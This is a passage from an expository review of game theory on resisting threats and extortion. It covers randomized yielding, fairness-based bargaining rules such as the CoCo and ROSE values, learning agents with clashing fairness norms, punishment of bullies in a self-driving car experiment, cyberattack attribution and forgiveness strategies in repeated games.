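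Requiring certainty may be too cautious. Schelling notes that his model divides people into two classes, such as burglars who steal for money and those who steal for fun, so raising the chance of punishment above a certain level deters nobody new. If people instead vary gradually, each increase deters a few more. Similarly, if threateners vary gradually, each increase in a target's probability of yielding should attract a few more of them, and the target might reasonably accept a few extra threats in return for having fewer carried out.

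### Making the odds believable

Players usually randomise to keep an opponent guessing. A goalkeeper who always dives left, for example, is easy to beat. Schelling points out that in games where the players share some interests, a player often wants the other side to predict her strategy correctly. The target of a threat needs the threatener to know the probability that she will yield before he decides whether to threaten her, but he must not know the result of the random draw.

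The second condition is easy to get wrong. If the shopkeeper rolls her die every morning and racketeers can find out the result, they will all come on the days she is going to pay, when the rule gives her no protection. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) distinguishes committing to a random choice from choosing at random what to commit to. In the paper's example, a player who commits to a 49:51 mixture of two actions averages 2.49, compared with 2 for committing to a single action. Choosing a single action at random and then committing to it could never beat committing to the best single action. So the shopkeeper has to commit to the odds early and roll only after she receives the demand.

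*Probabilistic Negotiation* reports an attempt to do this at work. Its author, who ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, wanted an accurate rating in his year-end review. He gave his boss a list of probabilities that he would stay: 100% with the highest possible rating, 90% with an average one, 70% with one below average and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

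His boss did not see the roll because, the employee explained, if he had rolled low he would not have wanted to give the company extra notice while he looked for another job. He had offered to prove the roll was fair by hashing a random seed, but his boss thought that was unnecessary. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data. If someone publishes the hash of a secret number and later reveals the number, anyone can check that it is the same one.

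This is not quite enough, because the person who picks the number may know what roll it will produce. The usual remedy is for the other side to supply a second number after seeing the fingerprint, so that both numbers determine the roll. A public lottery drawn after the threat would also work. The employee did none of these things, and he stayed, so the episode is little evidence of whether he would have quit on a bad roll. His colleagues were also used to thinking in probabilities, and one commenter warned that elsewhere he would probably have lost his coworkers' trust and got a reputation for playing tricky games whenever he didn't get his way.

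Without such a proof, the target has to rely on its record. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies players who commit by building a reputation when others see only part of what they do. Observers may be able to tell which group an action belongs to but not which action in the group was taken. If two strategies give each group the same total probability, observers can't distinguish the strategies, and the player can switch between them unnoticed. Racketeers may learn whether the shopkeeper paid but not whether she rolled a die. If she pays one demand in six, they can't tell whether she is following the die or giving in to whichever racketeer frightens her most. The second policy would encourage racketeers to be frightening.

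Even her overall rate would be hard to learn. A shopkeeper with a one-in-three chance of paying each demand would make two payments or fewer in twelve demands about 18% of the time, so people could easily mistake her for one who pays one in six. A policy that deters most threats also gives people few chances to observe it. Samin had AI systems in mind more than shopkeepers, and programs that can read each other's code could check the odds directly, which people mostly can't do.

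She must also roll only once per dispute. If a racketeer can repeat his demand after each refusal, and she rolls again each time with a one-in-six chance of paying, he has about a 52% chance of being paid within four attempts. Similarly, in bargaining, a proposer who asks for $9 of $10 and offers an equal split if the responder refuses averages a little over $7, because she accepts the first offer more than half the time and always accepts the second.

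The responder could refuse to consider any further offers, but sometimes the proposer has a good reason to make a new one. He may have tried another buyer and found that the deal is worth more to him than he thought. Samin suggests that the responder turn down the early offers, explain the rule, and roll only for what seems to be the final offer. The responder then has to judge which offer is final, and the proposer has a reason to mislead her about that.

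The hardest requirement is to follow through. When the roll comes up "refuse", the shopkeeper is in the same position as someone who promised never to yield, and she will be tempted to roll again or decide that this case is an exception. She has no comparable temptation to refuse when the roll comes up "pay", so her mistakes will tend to make her pay too often. If she aims to pay 15% of the time but also gives in to one in forty of the demands she should refuse, she will pay about 17% of the time, which is above the ceiling.

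She could give up control of the decision, as banks did with their locks, and have a lawyer or a machine carry out the result. That might work when only money is at stake. But it is hard to imagine a government telling a hostage's family that it would have paid if the random number had been lower, even if the rule saved more hostages than refusing every time.

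## Yielding a fair share, and who decides what is fair

A target who doesn't want to leave the outcome to chance can always give up part of what the other side demands, but she has to decide how much. She could give the other side its fair share, but honest people disagree about what is fair, and a threatener has good reason to pretend to disagree.

### Settling for less if the other side gets less too

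When two sides disagree about what is fair, Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes accepting less than a fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a target who thinks (12, 12) is fair can therefore accept (10, 11), with her own payoff written first, but not (9, 14).

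The essay also describes how two players could arrive at a bargain like (10, 11). Each player writes a list of bargains, starting with the one they think is fair. Every later bargain is worse for both players, but the list's writer loses more, as in Yudkowsky's example of (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The list ends while the bargains are still well above what the players would get without a deal. The players then settle on the best bargain that both lists allow.

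Suppose the opponent honestly thinks that (11, 13) is fair. (The four-round game can't produce exactly that pair, but Yudkowsky's numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) Both players give way at the rate in his example, so whenever one drops 2 below their own idea of a fair share, the other has to drop 1. At (10, 11), the target is 2 below the 12 she thinks she deserves, and the opponent is 1 below the 12 she thinks he deserves. By his own reckoning, he is 2 below his 13 and she is 1 below her 11. This bargain is on both players' lists, and no other bargain on both lists gives either player more. The opponent's different idea of fairness leaves him with 1 less than the 12 he would have got by agreeing with her.

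The penalty has to take into account what the opponent can get elsewhere. A seller might penalize a stingy buyer by selling him only half the paperclips he wants at the low price he demands. But the buyer loses nothing if the shop next door will sell him the other half at the same price.

Under the rule, a racketeer gets almost nothing. He deserves zero, so the shopkeeper can pay him only if he still loses money. If each visit costs him 1, she can pay a little less than 1. A kidnapper who settles for a tenth of his original demand still profits, so the family shouldn't pay even that. The rule is more useful when both sides have a real claim, as when two governments threaten each other over a border.

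### Armstrong's rule

In the comments on the essay, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler rule. Each player names a bargain they consider fair, and each gets the amount the other named for them. In the example, the target thinks the opponent deserves 12 and the opponent thinks the target deserves 11, so the result is (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). Neither can gain by exaggerating, because what a player names determines only what the other player gets.

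Another commenter pointed out that this is Yudkowsky's rule with the penalty set to zero. Without a penalty, an opponent also loses nothing by exaggerating. The pirates from the previous section, who pick whatever is worse for the other player when they have nothing at stake, would therefore name a tiny amount for the target. So would an opponent with a slight taste for cruelty, and an honest one might do it by mistake. Under Yudkowsky's rule, all of them would lose something by doing so.

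A defender of Armstrong's rule replied that Yudkowsky's penalty was "pure blackmail", because a player who imposes it wastes money to make the other accept her idea of fairness. The commenter who had raised the pirates thought the penalty could shrink towards zero as players got better at reading each other's decision rules. Armstrong saw that blackmail could return under his own rule. The players leave something unclaimed at (11, 12), and one can offer to be more generous on the condition that the other goes first.

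Yudkowsky himself argued for a penalty because a few people are pushovers. Suppose people meet in pairs to split $10, most of them think an equal split is fair, and a few will accept $4 if someone asks for $6. Under Armstrong's rule, anyone who asks for $6 gets it from the pushovers and still gets $5 from everyone else. Soon everybody asks for $6. When two of them meet, each offers the other $4, and they waste $2.

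A penalty can make asking for $6 unprofitable. Suppose every dollar that one player gives up costs the other 50 cents. A player who asks for $6 then gets only $4 from someone who believes in equal splits, and she gets $3. He gains $1 from each pushover and loses $1 with everyone else, so asking for $6 is profitable only if more than half of the people he meets are pushovers. If the penalty is 10 cents, it is profitable when more than a tenth are. In this example, the break-even share of pushovers always equals the penalty per dollar, so the penalty should be at least as high as the actual share of pushovers, and Armstrong's rule is safe only if there are none.

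Other commenters tried to reduce the waste. One suggested accepting (11, 13) with a probability of 80%, much like the rule in the previous section, which leaves the opponent with 12 on average and the target with 10.4. The commenter also suggested having a third person collect whatever the other two can't agree on, so that nothing is lost as long as neither of them can secretly bribe the third.

### Fair sets

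A 2017 post, *Cooperative Oracles*, generalises Yudkowsky's idea to any number of players. Each player has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which that player doesn't feel exploited, and this can include outcomes in which the player exploits others. The procedure considers only outcomes that are in everyone's fair set, and picks one that can't be improved for one player without making it worse for another.

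This works only if the fair sets overlap. The post proves that they do if each player always has a response that leaves that player feeling unexploited, whatever the others do. A small change in what the others do must also not force a sudden jump in a player's response.

In one of its examples, two players each choose how often to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 2. Each player thinks he should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always does, which would give him 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit he falls short of 1.1, he wants the other to fall 0.1 short of 0.8. The best outcome in both players' fair sets is for each to cooperate about 77% of the time and get about 0.77. They would each get 1 if both always cooperated, so two moderately greedy players lose a bit less than a quarter of that.

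In another example, one player considers any outcome fair as long as he cooperates, and the other feels exploited only if she gets less than he does. Every outcome in which he always cooperates is then in both fair sets, and the procedure gives no way to choose among them. These outcomes range from her always cooperating too, when both get 1, to her never cooperating, when she gets 2 and he loses 1.

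An outcome that both sides count as fair can also be terrible. Suppose the shopkeeper counts an outcome as fair only if she doesn't pay, and the racketeer counts it as fair if he either gets his money or smashes the shop. Both sets of fair outcomes meet the post's condition. The only outcome in both sets is the one where she refuses and he carries out his threat to smash the shop, so the procedure recommends that outcome.

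### What is fair when one side can do harm

Yudkowsky's rule, Armstrong's rule and fair sets all need somebody to supply an idea of fairness. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and told readers to suppose they had a "magical" definition of the fair outcome. Economists have proposed ways to calculate a fair outcome. The simplest applies to two people who can pay each other money. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates it with two hot-dog vendors.

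Each vendor can go to the airport, where there are 80 customers, or to the beach, where there are 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they go to the same place, they share the customers equally.

| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at the airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| First vendor at the beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

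Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without a deal they both go there and make $400 between them. They would make $680 if the first vendor had the beach to himself. To work out how to share this, Kalai and Kalai split the game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. If *A* is the first player's payoff and *B* the second's, then

(*A*, *B*) = ((*A* + *B*)/2, (*A* + *B*)/2) + ((*A* − *B*)/2, (*B* − *A*)/2).

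In the cooperative part, the players always get the same amount, so they choose the highest total and take $340 each. In the competitive part, one player gains what the other loses. The first vendor tries to maximize half the difference between their payoffs, and the second tries to minimize it. Both do best by going to the beach, where half the difference is $100. Adding the two parts gives the first vendor $440 and the second $240. In practice, the first vendor would take the beach, earn $600 and pay the other $160 to stay at the airport.

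This result is the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that earlier solutions by John Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten all agree with it when players can pay each other. The CoCo value often looks like common sense. If one player can give up $1 so that the other gains $3, it has her do so in return for $2, and each gains $1 overall.

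But suppose one player owns goods worth 10 and the other can destroy them, losing 1 himself. The highest total is 10, so the cooperative part gives them 5 each. In the competitive part, the second player is 10 behind if he does nothing and 1 behind if he destroys the goods, because he then has −1 and the owner has nothing. Half of those differences are −5 and −0.5, so he prefers to destroy the goods. He gets 5 − 0.5, or 4.5, and the owner keeps 5.5. The owner pays him the 4.5 to leave her goods alone, so he never destroys them.

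Under this definition of fairness, the award is in general half the difference between the harm to the target and the cost to the threatener, or (*L* − *K*)/2. The racketeer, who could do 50 worth of damage at a cost of 2, would get 24, although he asked for only 10. Alice, who could destroy Bob's $10,000 by pressing a button that costs her $500, would get $4,750 instead of the $1,000 she demanded.

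Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that the CoCo value rewards people for inventing nastier and nastier ways to hurt each other. A player who acquires an option that costs him nothing and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 without ever using it.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the number is for. Kalai and Kalai wanted to guide an arbitrator, and the solutions they build on assume that each player can commit to a threat in case the talks fail. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) define a value for any number of players, which agrees with Kalai and Kalai's for two, and describe it as the economic worth of a player's position, including their ability to make threats. Such a value may be a good estimate of what a racketeer could get from people who all give in, but it is a bad rule for a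 target to follow because it rewards people for becoming racketeers.

The CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies a particular set of five axioms, so anyone who wants a different answer has to reject at least one of them. Diffractor rejects the axiom that gaining an extra option can never lower a player's value. Kalai and Kalai defend this axiom by arguing that an arbitrator should reward players for revealing what they could do, or at least not punish them. But an extra option can hurt a player in the game of chicken. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If he gets a steering wheel, the opponent can reasonably demand that he swerve some of the time.

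The axiom is wrong about the racketeer in the same way. If he were somehow bound to smash the shop unless the shopkeeper paid, and nobody had arranged this, paying him might be reasonable. But that doesn't mean she should pay him when he is free to leave the shop alone.

Diffractor suggested starting instead from what each player would do for their own benefit if the talks broke down, then sharing equally any gain over that. The racketeer gains nothing by smashing the shop if he can't get any more money, so he would leave it alone and the shopkeeper would owe him nothing. The hot-dog vendors would both go to the beach and, after sharing the gain, still end up with $440 and $240.

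Diffractor acknowledged two gaps in this proposal. Many games have several stable outcomes that could serve as the fallback, and players would disagree about which to use. With three or more players, what a group can get for itself also depends on whether everyone outside it cooperates.

A commenter raised a more basic objection. A driver in chicken can adopt the policy of going straight whenever talks fail, and doing so may get him more, so it is odd to rule the policy out as unrealistic. The commenter added that players might change their own preferences before bargaining to get a better fallback. For example, a racketeer who learned to enjoy smashing shops would have to be paid to stop. The commenter suggested letting talks fail occasionally and basing the fallback on what people then do. That would replace an assumption with evidence, but some threats would have to be carried out to get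 it.

### The ROSE value

In September 2022, Diffractor proposed a more precise replacement, the ROSE value, which stands for random-order surplus extraction. With two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. One player moves first and commits to an action.
2. The other would normally respond with whatever suits them best. The first player instead pays them just enough to choose the response with the highest total, and keeps the rest.
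3. The first player picks the action for which that remainder is largest, and is entitled to the amount.
4. The second player can then propose the plan with the highest total of all, give the first player that same amount and keep everything else.
5. The players swap places and repeat the calculation, and each gets the average of the two results.

If the first vendor moves first, he commits to the beach. The second would earn $100 by joining him, so he leaves her with $100 for going to the airport and keeps $580 of the $680. If she moves first, she commits to the beach too. He would earn $300 by joining her, so she can send him to the airport, leave him with $300 of their $440 and keep $140. He then proposes to take the beach alone, which leaves her with $140 and him with $540. On average, he gets $560 and she gets $120.

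The CoCo value gave her twice as much because her ability to cost him $300 by turning up at the beach counted in her favour. The ROSE value depends mostly on what she herself would gain by going.

The racketeer gets nothing. If he moves first and commits to smashing the shop, he destroys what the shopkeeper might have paid him to spare. If she moves first, she keeps her 50 and he has no reason to touch the shop. Diffractor proved this in general for harm that doesn't depend on what the target does. Giving players buttons that destroy any amount of each other's payoff, without lowering their own, doesn't change the ROSE value.

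Diffractor admitted that conditional threats, where the harm depends on how the target responds, still work. Nearly every threat made to get something is of this kind. The ROSE value avoids most of them by assuming that the first player can commit to an action but not to a reaction, such as smashing the shop unless the owner pays. Diffractor assumed this because players who could commit to reactions would all promise to do as much harm as possible unless they got their way.

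The racketeer can get around it by building the condition into an action. Suppose he rigs the shop to burn down unless the shopkeeper hands over goods worth 10. If he moves first, her best response is to hand them over, and he gets 10. If she moves first, she commits to keeping her goods, so he has no reason to rig the shop and gets nothing. Under the ROSE value, he therefore gets 5.

Under the ROSE value, a more destructive fire wouldn't raise his award, and Diffractor counted this as a large improvement on the CoCo value. But a bigger demand would raise it. If he asked for 49 of her 50, she would still rather hand it over than lose everything, and he would get 24.5, slightly more than the 24 he got under the CoCo value.

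Diffractor expected that if both players became good at such threats, the result would be close to tossing a coin to decide who wins outright. In effect, the ROSE value gives the threatener and the target the first move half the time each. That may be a reasonable guess when nobody knows who commits first, but a target who can commit before any threatener appears would give away too much by following it.

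The ROSE value can also be unfair to people who threaten nobody. In one commenter's example, a baker named Bob has baked some bread and can either give it to Alice or bin it. Bob gains nothing by keeping the bread once it exists, so Alice pays him a cent under the ROSE value. The commenter questioned how an honest baker could make a profit that way.

The commenter's answer was that Bob should call Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1 and she is sure to want the bread, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want it, she can promise to pay $2.02 if she does. Either promise covers his costs on average, but he earns only a cent on average, however much she likes bread. Under the CoCo value, he would get half of what the bread was worth to her beyond its cost.

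Destroying someone's goods and refusing to sell them bread both leave them worse off than they might have been, and a rule that gives people nothing for being able to destroy goods tends to give them little for being able to withhold bread. A baker with other customers is in a better position, because Alice has to match what they would pay. When there is only one buyer, the shopkeeper needs another way to distinguish a racketeer who wants half her shop from a supplier who wants half the profit on a sale.

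### Agents that learn different ideas of fairness

Two people can each follow a reasonable rule and still fail to agree because the rules differ. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with learning programs, because companies might one day train negotiating agents separately and then have them bargain with each other. It uses a small game in which two players want to go to the same concert. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing.

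Someone who wants the highest total should choose Bach, and someone who cares most about the worse-off player should choose Stravinsky. Tossing a coin between the two gives 3 and 1.5 on average, which is best by Nash's criterion, the product of the players' gains. Each choice follows from a respectable principle, but two players who insist on different principles get nothing.

The researchers compared four games. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two were the repeated concert game and a new version of the coin game. In the new coin game, the players get the highest total by always collecting certain coins together, but one player gains more from those coins. A fairer arrangement lets the player who gains less collect some coins alone.

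The researchers used two training methods. In one, each program takes into account how its own behaviour will change what the other learns. In the other, the programmers choose a standard of fairness, and the program cooperates by that standard and punishes a partner that departs from it. They then paired programs from separate training runs.

When a game had one obvious way to cooperate, programs from different runs usually cooperated. In the other two games, they did slightly worse if they shared a standard of fairness and much worse if their standards differed. In the new coin game, some of the punishing programs treated partners that followed a different fair standard as cheats and retaliated.

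The researchers scored each pair of programs from 0, for a complete breakdown, to 1, for the best result by either standard. In the new coin game, two programs that aimed for the highest total scored 0.82, and two that aimed to avoid inequality scored 0.95. When the first player aimed for the highest total and the second aimed to avoid inequality, they scored 0.12. With the standards swapped, they scored 0.92. The likely reason is that in the first case each program held to the standard that favoured itself, while in the second each accepted the one that favoured its partner.

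Stastny and colleagues then built a program that could follow either standard. If its partner seemed to have a different idea of fairness, it picked a standard again at random, and it punished only behaviour that fitted neither. Two such programs scored 0.91. But a flexible program always ends up following the standard of a partner who refuses to change. The paper also proves that this can't be avoided entirely. A player who reaches good results with all partners, whatever their idea of fairness, gives some of them a reason to be stubborn. The target of a threat has the same problem with committed threateners.

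The experiments used tiny programs in simple games, and each program knew exactly what its partner would gain or lose, which real negotiators rarely do. The researchers also discarded some runs, such as those in which a program trained to seek the highest total in the concert game learned the equal outcome instead. The scores therefore show how badly separately trained programs can clash, but they are a poor guide to how often such clashes would happen.

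Later studies have mostly examined whether training can produce fair behaviour. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) gave learning agents social norms for judging each other's reputations. In theory, several norms could sustain both fairness and cooperation, but agents trained under some of them never learned to behave that way. A strict norm called stern judging was the most robust. Under it, agents earn a good reputation by helping those in good standing and refusing to help those in bad standing, and a bad reputation by doing the reverse.

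*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews several studies of negotiating agents, concludes that training alone can't reliably make them fair, and argues for limiting what an agent can agree to while it is negotiating. One study found that training agents purely to maximise reward made their bargains lopsided. But another got nearly equal bargains by changing the order of the training tasks, and a third got equal splits when agents competed in a market that favoured such splits. The evidence in the review supports a weaker conclusion, that agents learn whatever idea of fairness their training rewards. Hard limits would stop an agent from accepting a bargain outside them, but somebody would still have to set them, and two companies could easily set them differently.

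## Punishing those who threaten

The policies so far limit what the racketeer can win. The shopkeeper can also increase his losses by retaliating, for instance by testifying against him, paying a lawyer to pursue him or having someone wreck his car. *K* already includes any trouble he would face without effort from her.

### What a penalty does to the ceiling

Suppose the shopkeeper imposes a loss of *R* on the racketeer whenever he carries out his threat. He then stands to lose *K* + *R* instead of *K*, so threatening her doesn't pay as long as

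*q* < *e*(*K* + *R*) / (*G* + *e*(*K* + *R*)).

This is the extortion ceiling from the section on set probabilities, with *R* added to *K*. The extension is simple arithmetic and does not come from any of the works discussed here.

In the running example, if the racketeer is sure to carry out his threat, an *R* of 8 raises the ceiling from 1/6 to 1/2, because he now loses as much from a refusal as he gains from a payment. Against a committed racketeer, the shopkeeper's average loss falls from about 43 to 30 plus half the cost of retaliating. Retaliating therefore lowers her average loss against him if it costs her less than about 27.

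| Ceiling | *R* needed if he always carries out the threat | *R* needed if he does so half the time | Her average loss to a committed racketeer, before the cost of retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0 | 2 | 43 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 18 | 30 |
| 2/3 | 18 | 38 | 23 |
| 9/10 | 88 | 178 | 14 |

Raising the ceiling takes increasingly large penalties. A penalty of 8 saves her 13, and adding another 80 saves her only 16 more. The racketeer also has to believe that she will retaliate. If he thinks there is a one in four chance that she will, a penalty of 8 has an expected value of only 2, and the ceiling is 29%.

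A penalty for carrying out threats doesn't deter bluffers, who never carry them out. To deter them, the shopkeeper has to punish the demand itself. If the racketeer faces a penalty of 8 for making a demand, whether or not she pays, a bluffer gains nothing as long as she pays less than 4/5 of the time, and a racketeer who always carries out his threats gains nothing as long as she pays less than 5/6 of the time. With a penalty above 10, either one loses by making the demand even if she always pays.

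A racketeer who faces the same penalty whether or not he smashes the shop has no extra reason to leave it standing. The shopkeeper therefore needs him to face a further penalty if he smashes it. She also has to be able to report him after paying, which is dangerous if he can come back.

### Keeping the punishment small

If she can choose among several punishments, she should pick the one that harms her least and still makes threatening not worthwhile. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for finding it. Engineers program self-driving cars to be cautious, so a human driver can force one to give way by driving aggressively. The cars could discourage this by punishing bullies later. The folk theorem in game theory shows that players who meet repeatedly can keep each other cooperating in this way. But the harshest punishment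 might be a deliberate crash.

Cooper and colleagues looked for a policy that keeps the bully's payoff at or below a chosen cap and, within that limit, maximizes the car's payoff. They called this policy a Stackelberg punishment because, as in other Stackelberg games, the car commits first and the bully makes his best reply. With no cap, it is the best commitment the car can make.

The method adapts an existing algorithm for games in which two players take turns. It draws the game as a tree of possible moves and works backwards from the end:

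1. At each final position, the algorithm records what each player gets.
2. Where the car moves, it can choose any branch or randomise between two of them. The algorithm keeps the results that are best for the car at each level of payoff for the driver.
3. Where the driver moves, the algorithm assumes that the car will make the other branches as unattractive as it can. It keeps every result that the driver would still prefer to those.
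4. At the starting position, it picks the result that is best for the car among those at or below the cap.

The researchers tested the idea in an online game with a one-lane bridge. Each participant drove one car and a program drove the other. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross. The car that started closer had the right of way, but a participant who drove onto the bridge anyway could force the program's car to back off.

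Without a cap, the car's best commitment was to bully the human every time, and the harshest punishment was to block the bridge forever. The researchers set the cap at 2 cents, so the car punished a participant by driving onto the bridge and blocking it for 18 seconds. It did this in the round after the participant bullied it, and otherwise followed the right-of-way rules. It also honked while a participant was bullying it and throughout each punishing round.

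All 16 people who bullied a car that never punished them did so again. Of the 31 who bullied the punishing car, 17 did so at least once more and 14 stopped after the first time. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the horn may explain part of it, since only the punishing car used one. One participant wrote that a single slow round had been enough to show that bullying wasn't worthwhile.

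The drivers met the same car twenty times, so it could punish a driver in the next round. On a real road it would probably never see that driver again, and other cars with access to a shared record would have to do the punishing. The method also becomes impractical in large games where moves are simultaneous or their effects are uncertain, because no known algorithm solves such games quickly. The cap often falls on a random mixture of two policies. *Pure or Unstable* showed that such mixtures are vulnerable to an opponent who breaks ties unhelpfully, so a cautious punisher would aim a little below the cap.

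In the shopkeeper's case, the cap on the racketeer's payoff is zero, which is what he would get by staying at home. A punishment that leaves him slightly below zero is enough to deter him, and a harsher one only adds to her losses. She may still want to punish a little more than necessary in case he underestimates her.

### Carrying out the punishment

After a racketeer smashes a shop, the shopkeeper is as tempted to abandon the planned punishment as a government is to break its promise never to pay ransoms.

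People sometimes carry out such punishments, even against strangers they won't knowingly meet again. *Credible Threats*, a draft paper by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), reports an experiment with 294 participants. In one version of its game, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab. If she grabs, he can accept, which gives her $17 and him $3, or punish her by leaving both with nothing. A second player who cared only about money would always accept.

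In half of the sessions, the second player could send a message first. Allowing messages raised the rate at which first players shared from 41% to 58%. In the simpler of the two games, first players shared 66% of the time after a message that threatened punishment and 46% after any other message. When first players grabbed anyway, 43% of the second players who had threatened punishment carried it out, compared with 18% of those who had sent some other message.

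Dufwenberg and colleagues argue that making a threat leads a person to expect a fair share, so he is angrier when he doesn't get it and becomes willing to pay for revenge. The effect on first players fits this account. The evidence on second players is weaker, because they chose their own messages and those who meant to punish may have been more likely to say so. The overall rate of punishment was 30% with or without messages.

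Second players also punished less often when it cost them more. In the simpler game with no messages allowed, they punished 65% of the grabs when punishing cost them $1 and 8% when it cost them $5. The shopkeeper's threat to retaliate is therefore more believable if retaliating is cheap for her, which is another reason to choose the cheapest punishment that works.

Even a believable threat of punishment won't deter a racketeer who is committed to carrying out his own threat, and punishing him then adds to the damage. When he smashes the shop, he and the shopkeeper lose a total of 52. If she then spends 5 to make him lose another 8, the total rises to 65. Court damages avoid most of this added loss, because the 8 he loses goes to her and only the legal costs are wasted.

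### Hitting the wrong party

To punish the racketeer, the shopkeeper also has to know who he is. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a model, motivated by cyberattacks, of what happens when a victim isn't sure. One defender faces several possible attackers and decides whom to punish based on imperfect evidence. She may see an attack when nobody attacked, miss one that happened or blame the wrong attacker.

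Victims have blamed the wrong attacker, missed an attack, and mistaken a test for an attack. In 1998, the US Defense Department found intruders in its networks, suspected Iraq, and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking Iran's centrifuges, Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, but it was a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.

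In the model, a potential attacker compares his gain from attacking with the *increase* it causes in his chance of being punished, so punishing innocent people weakens deterrence as well as being unjust. Suppose the shopkeeper would punish a gang 60% of the time when it was guilty and 20% of the time when it had done nothing. Attacking raises the gang's risk of punishment by only 40 percentage points, so an *R* of 8 counts as 3.2. This lowers the ceiling on the probability of yielding from 50% to about 34%.

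The defender in the model retaliates when her benefit from punishing the guilty party exceeds the expected cost of punishing an innocent one. This links attackers who have nothing to do with each other. Suppose two gangs operate in the town, and a witness to an attack names the right one four times in five. If the gangs are equally active, a witness who names the second gang is right 80% of the time. If the first gang starts carrying out four attacks in five, a witness who names the second gang is right only half the time, because the first gang's many attacks produce as many mistaken accusations as the second gang's few attacks produce correct ones. A shopkeeper who retaliates only when at least 60% sure now won't retaliate against the second gang, which gives that gang a reason to attack more.

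Baliga and colleagues see this happening between states. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, when North Korea was already a prime suspect in such attacks. The researchers conclude that a country concentrating on its two or three worst enemies makes attacks easier for everyone else, which in turn gives those enemies more places to hide.

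Better evidence usually helps but can backfire. Suppose that whenever a witness names the second gang, the shopkeeper is 65% sure it is guilty and retaliates. She then hires an investigator, who makes her 95% sure in a third of these cases and leaves her only 50% sure in the rest. She stops retaliating in the doubtful cases. The second gang used to be punished whenever a witness correctly named it, but now it escapes in about half of those cases. She might do better if she could commit in advance to retaliating in some of the doubtful cases.

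Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit in advance to how she will respond should retaliate more than she otherwise would after some kinds of evidence, but perhaps less after especially ambiguous evidence. She should also focus on the attacker who is easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for a general audience, the same economists warn that hitting back hard after every cyberattack risks punishing the wrong party and starting a catastrophic conflict.

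Threats are easier to trace than surprise attacks in one respect, because the threatener has to give the target some way to comply. A racketeer who wants 10 every month has to send someone to collect it. Tracing is harder when payment can be anonymous, or when one gang smashes a shop in another gang's name.

### Feuds and forgiveness

A racketeer who believes he was punished unjustly may hit back, and the shopkeeper will see this as a new attack. Baliga and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2014) in which players can't tell whether the other side started a conflict or an earlier member of their own side did. The conflict goes through cycles, ending only when one side risks a peaceful move and the other responds in kind.

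Game theorists have studied the same problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Direct Reciprocity*, a textbook chapter, describes strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move. Each consists of two probabilities, the chance of cooperating after the opponent cooperated and the chance after the opponent defected. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is (1, 0). It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, including a second one with 62 entries, many designed to beat it.

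Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other defects in reply, and they take turns punishing each other until another accident breaks the pattern. In Yudkowsky's version of the game, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 a round, two such players average only 2.5 in the long run, however rare the accidents are.

Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. In 1992 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund gave a formula for how often. Let *T* be the payoff to a lone defector and *S* the payoff to the player he exploits, and let *M* be what each gets if both cooperate and *D* what each gets if both defect. The highest safe probability of forgiving is the smaller of

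1 − (*T* − *M*)/(*M* − *S*) and (*M* − *D*)/(*T* − *D*).

*M* is the fair result, *T* is what the opponent gets when the other player gives in, *D* is what he gets when she doesn't, and *S* is what he gets in a round when he is punished. The first expression applies to an opponent who defects once and then goes back to cooperating. He gains *T* − *M* in the round when he defects and loses *M* − *S* in the next unless he is forgiven. The second applies to an opponent who defects every time, and it is the same as the general concession ceiling.

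In Yudkowsky's version of the game, *T* is 5, *M* is 3, *D* is 2 and *S* is 0, and both expressions give 1/3. Two players who forgive a third of the time take about three rounds, on average, to return to cooperation after an accident. In the more common version of the game, *D* is 1, so the second expression rises to 1/2, but the first still limits forgiveness to 1/3.

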